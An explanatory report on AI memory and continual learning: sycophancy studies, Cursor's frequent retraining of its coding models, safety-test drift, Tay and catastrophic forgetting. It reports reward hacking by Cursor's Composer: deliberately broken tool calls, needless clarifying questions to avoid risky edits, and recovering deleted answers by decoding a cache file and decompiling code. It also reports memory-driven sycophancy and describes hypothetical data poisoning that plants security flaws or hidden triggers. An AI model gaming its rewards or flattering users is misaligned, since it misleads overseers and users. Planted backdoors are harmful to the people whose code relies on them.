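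They compared three memory systems with a simpler arrangement, in which the model read the whole earlier conversation. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar jump on the moral questions, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. All five models in the test became more sycophantic with memory.

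The main cause seems to be information missing from the notes. The full conversation contains the user's mistake and the assistant's reply, but on the moral questions, Mem0 reduced this to one or two short notes, mostly about what the user believed. If someone insists that barley is gluten-free and ChatGPT corrects them, a system of this kind may record the claim without the correction.

Further tests support this explanation. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which appears to store more of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism and admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. A user who tells the chatbot they were wrong may therefore get better answers later than one who accepts the correction silently.

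Notes from memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the simulated user was right and the model had originally been wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions and about 40% of the scientific ones. The models seem to follow the notes whether the user is right or wrong.

These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because each stored misconception concerned exactly the question that followed, whereas a real memory contains many unrelated notes. The models may also have reasonably treated a note about a user's values as a request to answer by those values. This could explain the gap between moral and scientific questions, since a user's beliefs about chemistry don't affect the correct answer. The researchers tested products that developers build into their own software, not ChatGPT's memory.

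*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten cases. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

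Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
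| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in fewer than a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. The requests didn't concern anything in the students' earlier conversations, so the profiles contained no excuse for the behaviour in question. The increase also didn't depend on how well a model understood a student's personality.

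Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise had more influence than the personal information. Only the memory profiles, not the full conversations, came with that instruction. Similarly, on the first day of DeepMind's trial, the memory group reacted differently to a chatbot that had the instructions but no memories. In both studies, the wording of a prompt may have caused an effect that a reader would naturally attribute to memory.

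Adding text to the context can make a model more sycophantic even when the text isn't about the user. Llama 4 Scout's sycophantic answers rose by 15 points when it received unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any user. The results for GPT-5.1 are more encouraging, because they show that a model can receive a memory profile without becoming more agreeable. GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five models, but one model isn't enough to tell whether developers have solved the problem.

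Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Including a student's conversations in the context made no overall difference. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more its explanations leaned that way. The difference between no understanding of the student's politics and a very accurate one was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Memory can therefore affect which side of an issue a user hears about even when the question doesn't state an opinion.

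These experiments measured the chatbot's answers, while DeepMind's trial measured people's reactions, so the trial's null results don't contradict them. A person can get more one-sided advice without feeling closer to the chatbot or noticing anything wrong. The test of over-reliance would not have detected this either, because it was about the uses of a household object and the AI had no opinion from the participant to agree with.

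DeepMind's trial also used a different kind of memory, with summaries that included a neutral account of the whole conversation, including what the model had said. Bensal and colleagues found that two similar changes to a memory system, keeping the assistant's messages and summarising the history, each reduced sycophancy. The chatbot in DeepMind's trial may therefore have avoided much of the problem seen with Mem0. The researchers could check this using their transcripts of 4,960 conversations, about a third of them with each kind of chatbot. Raters who didn't know which group a transcript came from could count how often the chatbot suggested that the participant might be partly at fault.

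## Cursor: a coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, began changing the weights of its own models several times a day, based on what programmers did with the output. Memory and custom instructions, by contrast, don't change a model's weights. Cursor described this system in 2025 and early 2026. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). When Cursor announced the sale, it promised stronger models but didn't mention the rapid retraining, so the system may have changed since.

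### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and if its confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reported that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

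Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to stay silent. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had apparently used a separate filter in 2022 that estimated the chance of acceptance and hid any suggestion below 15%. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions. In a simplified version of its method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

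expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward for showing a suggestion than for showing nothing if and only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which relies on this formula:

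∇J = average of [ R × ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model assigned to that action, and R is the reward. ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training therefore makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely.

The formula works only if the average is over actions by the current policy. Suppose this morning's data show that programmers reject many long suggestions, so Cursor trains the model to make shorter ones. If Cursor trained on the same data again, the rewards would still push the model towards shorter suggestions, and it could keep shortening them until they were useless. Cursor needs programmers' reactions to the new suggestions to tell when they are short enough.

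Engineers call such fresh data on-policy. To get it, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

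0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions. If they had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions (an invented figure), they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does much longer tasks. A programmer describes what they want, and Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open, roughly trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

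Most of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated copies of a programmer's computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe how Cursor then continues the training on real use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards.
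3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own set of real programming problems, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Cursor and Fireworks, the company that provides much of the infrastructure, also had to move the weights quickly. A full copy of the model is about a terabyte, but one step of reinforcement learning changes only some of the weights. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Fireworks' Dmytro Dzhulgakov explains that the companies send only the differences, which can be about a twentieth of the size. The servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to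 swap the weights.

Real use has one big advantage over simulation, because the person giving the instructions is hard to imitate, even though the computer is fairly easy. PRISM-X also found people hard to imitate when GPT-4o played its participants. In other ways, real use is worse for training. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training process can compare the attempts. A real user sees one attempt, so a success on an easy task may look the same as a success on a hard one. This makes the rewards noisy, so Cursor needs a lot of data for each training step. Its processors also sit idle for long periods while it waits for data from the newest checkpoint.

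In the same interview, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, also says that Cursor can only use this method to improve a model that is already good, because nobody will use a bad model long enough to give it feedback.

In October 2025, another team, RLinf, tried to reproduce Cursor's method for Tab but did not have enough users, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the completions in their place. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a small code-completion model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and overtook a model from the same family with about twenty times as many weights. The small model may partly have learned to produce completions that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

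### The results for Composer 1.5

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the model before Composer 2, in an A/B test. With real-time training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no error margins, number of users or starting levels. If the percentages are relative and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before (an invented figure), the share would now be about 9.7%, a modest gain that could add up over many cycles.

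An edit that the programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, because the programmer has usually had a chance to run the code. But it isn't proof, since code with a security hole can stay in a project for years if nobody notices. Cursor has kept its reward formula secret, so outsiders can't tell how far its A/B test measured the same things the model had just learned to maximise. That kind of overlap was a weakness in OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update.

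### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer raised its reward without doing better work. Both happened because of gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward.

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

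Broken calls gave the model a higher expected reward on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success is scored +1, a failure −1 and a broken call 0. If p is the chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so a broken call is better whenever p is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures. With a broken call at −1, a real attempt is better whenever p is above zero. Cursor's post doesn't explain how the company discovered the behaviour.

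In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalised for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than editing. Cursor saw in its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. An individual programmer would have had trouble noticing the problem, because any one of the questions might have been sensible.

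Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who need working code complain, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is reasonable for failures that programmers can see, but it assumes that users recognise bad work. It is much weaker for a habit that pleases them, such as flattery.

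Simulated training also produced hacks. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May 2026, Cursor created practice tasks by deleting features from working software and asking the model to rebuild them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model sometimes recovered the deleted information instead, once by decoding a leftover cache file and once by decompiling Java code. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

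Long tasks are also difficult to train on, because one reward for hundreds of steps gives little information about which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after the model called one that didn't exist. The hint changed the model's next-token probabilities, and Cursor trained the model to produce similar probabilities without it. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied much the same principle to conversations, using the user's complaint as the hint.

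### One policy for all programmers

Frequent retraining keeps Composer close to what its users as a group currently reward, but it doesn't fit the model to any one of them. Apart from temporary A/B tests, everyone on a given checkpoint gets the same policy. If programmers at one company dislike comments in their code and most others want them, the pooled feedback will favour comments, and retraining every five hours will only move the model towards that majority preference sooner.

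In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues were "exploring" ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work, which may be difficult. The programmer Sean Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that companies have been trying since 2023 to fine-tune models on a single organisation's code, and that this doesn't reliably teach a model how the code works. He sees little reason to expect an automatic process to do better. Cursor's method would also learn from people's reactions, so the model might pick up a team's preferences even if it didn't learn how the team's software works.

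The method also does little to correct outdated facts. Dzhulgakov says that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning transfer new knowledge, while reinforcement learning sharpens behaviour. A five-hour-old Composer checkpoint may therefore lack information about a programming library released last week, unless the library appears in the context.

### The state of continual learning

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it learned before. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) mentioned Cursor's Tab model as a partial answer, but noted that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

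Some people at the labs expected this to change soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Research on the problem has grown. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, proposes a service that hides the updates behind an ordinary chat interface, so developers can keep using an agent as before while it improves. But OpenAI and Anthropic still sell access to fixed versions of their models.

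Goedecke observes that a company could keep updating a model's weights by running its existing post-training on new conversations, and he guesses that OpenAI already does so internally. The hard part is doing this automatically without making the model worse. Training runs go wrong in ways that engineers have to notice and correct, and two runs on the same data can produce models of different quality.

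### Safety tests and small changes that add up

A safety test describes only the checkpoint it was run on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason for their request, such as testing their own company's security. A model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, including when a user is lying. The original test results then no longer apply, even though nobody has attacked the model.

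Cursor's system is less extreme than this, because each checkpoint stays fixed until the next one and has to pass tests before release. But the tests must fit into a few hours, which is enough time for software to check whether a model still writes working code. A general assistant also has to pass tests in which experts probe whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and those take much longer.

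Small changes can also accumulate if a company compares each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose its tests can't detect a drop of 0.1 percentage points in how often the model refuses dangerous requests. If every checkpoint is worse by that amount, the total after 100 checkpoints is 10 points. At five hours each, that takes three weeks:

100 × 5 hours = 500 hours ≈ 21 days

The company can prevent this by also comparing every checkpoint with one fixed, thoroughly tested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule, which limits how far a model may drift before someone must evaluate it again. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned from use. A company can do both without keeping the weights fixed for months, so the need for testing is a reason to make updates slower and better documented rather than to stop them.

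Customers have a related reason to prefer fixed weights. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

### Weak signals in conversation

Cursor has a reward that most chatbots lack. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that wherever a company can measure how well a deployed system performs, the system should never stop learning. Their examples are completed rides on a ride-sharing platform and accepted suggestions from a coding assistant. They think that training a model and then freezing it only postpones the problem of a changing world.

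A conversation about a divorce or a sore knee has no such measure, because the user may never report whether the advice worked. Since real interactions rarely provide a numerical reward, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes learning from the text that comes back, such as error messages and descriptions of what happened. This suits tasks where the environment reports a result. In ordinary chats, a model can learn in a similar way from the follow-up messages that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, but those messages don't show whether the user is right.

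### Tay and the risk of poisoned data

The best-known attempt to let a chatbot learn from the public ended within a day. Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman, on 23 March 2016. Tay used people's replies to refine how it talked, according to *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter and more personal the more people chatted with it.

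Twitter users sent Tay abusive messages, and it began posting racist and sexist ones. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours (International Business Times, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Lee added that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

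Tay was a much simpler system than today's assistants, and a company that tests each checkpoint before release would very probably catch a model that had started to post slurs. Attacks that are harder to detect are more worrying. Goedecke warns that an attacker could use training data to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only later, for example once the model has access to someone's payments. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they included the trigger.

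The amount of data Tab receives offers only limited protection against manipulation. An attacker making 1,000 requests a day from each of 1,000 accounts would send only 0.25% of Tab's daily total. But if those million requests all concerned one obscure programming library, they could be most of the data about it. The attacker could then try to teach Tab to suggest a particular security flaw by accepting every suggestion that contained it and rejecting the others. This attack is hypothetical, and Cursor may well have defences against it.

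### Lost skills

New training can also damage old abilities, because a neural network stores old and new abilities in the same weights. Researchers call a sudden loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago. The risk is smaller for Cursor because, according to Cassano, the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor. Few Composer users will mind if it gets worse at writing poems. The same loss would bother ChatGPT's users, and an assistant could also lose its safety training.

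One standard defence makes the important weights harder to change. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the new data + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

For each weight i, θᵢ* is its old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the earlier tasks depended on that weight. A higher λ makes the penalty protect old skills more, at the expense of new ones. The company still has to decide which earlier tasks to measure, which is hard for an assistant that people use for almost everything.

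Google Research took another approach on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni. While in use, the model holds new information in short-term parts of the network. During a scheduled pause, the training process copies this information into unused weights, to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and then trains the model on examples the model generated itself. When a model learned to translate several new languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell.

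This is a promising research result, but Google has not announced a product that uses it. If Google adopted the method, a single published knowledge cutoff would no longer mean much. People outside the company might also have no way of knowing when a model had learned something.

### Separate weights for each user

Retraining one shared model every few hours is expensive, but giving each user their own weights would cost far more. At a terabyte per copy, 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would need 1.2 billion terabytes of storage. Computing would also cost more, because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. Keeping one shared model and storing a small personal addition for each user avoids most of the storage cost.

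Separate weights would also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally brings the discrimination back. The agent caused the change but knows the least about how to prevent it. An inspector who had approved the original model would know little about the agent's version.

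Upgrades are also a problem. If a model has spent six months adjusting to one company's work, what it has learned is in its weights and may not transfer to its successor. The company would have to choose between a better model and one adapted to its work. Goedecke compares this to some users' reluctance to give up GPT-4o.

A long context might make such personal weights unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* criticises labs for throwing away their most valuable data, but presents the opposing view that a model may not need new weights if six months of work can fit in its context. Text is also easier to inspect, delete and move to another model than weight changes are.
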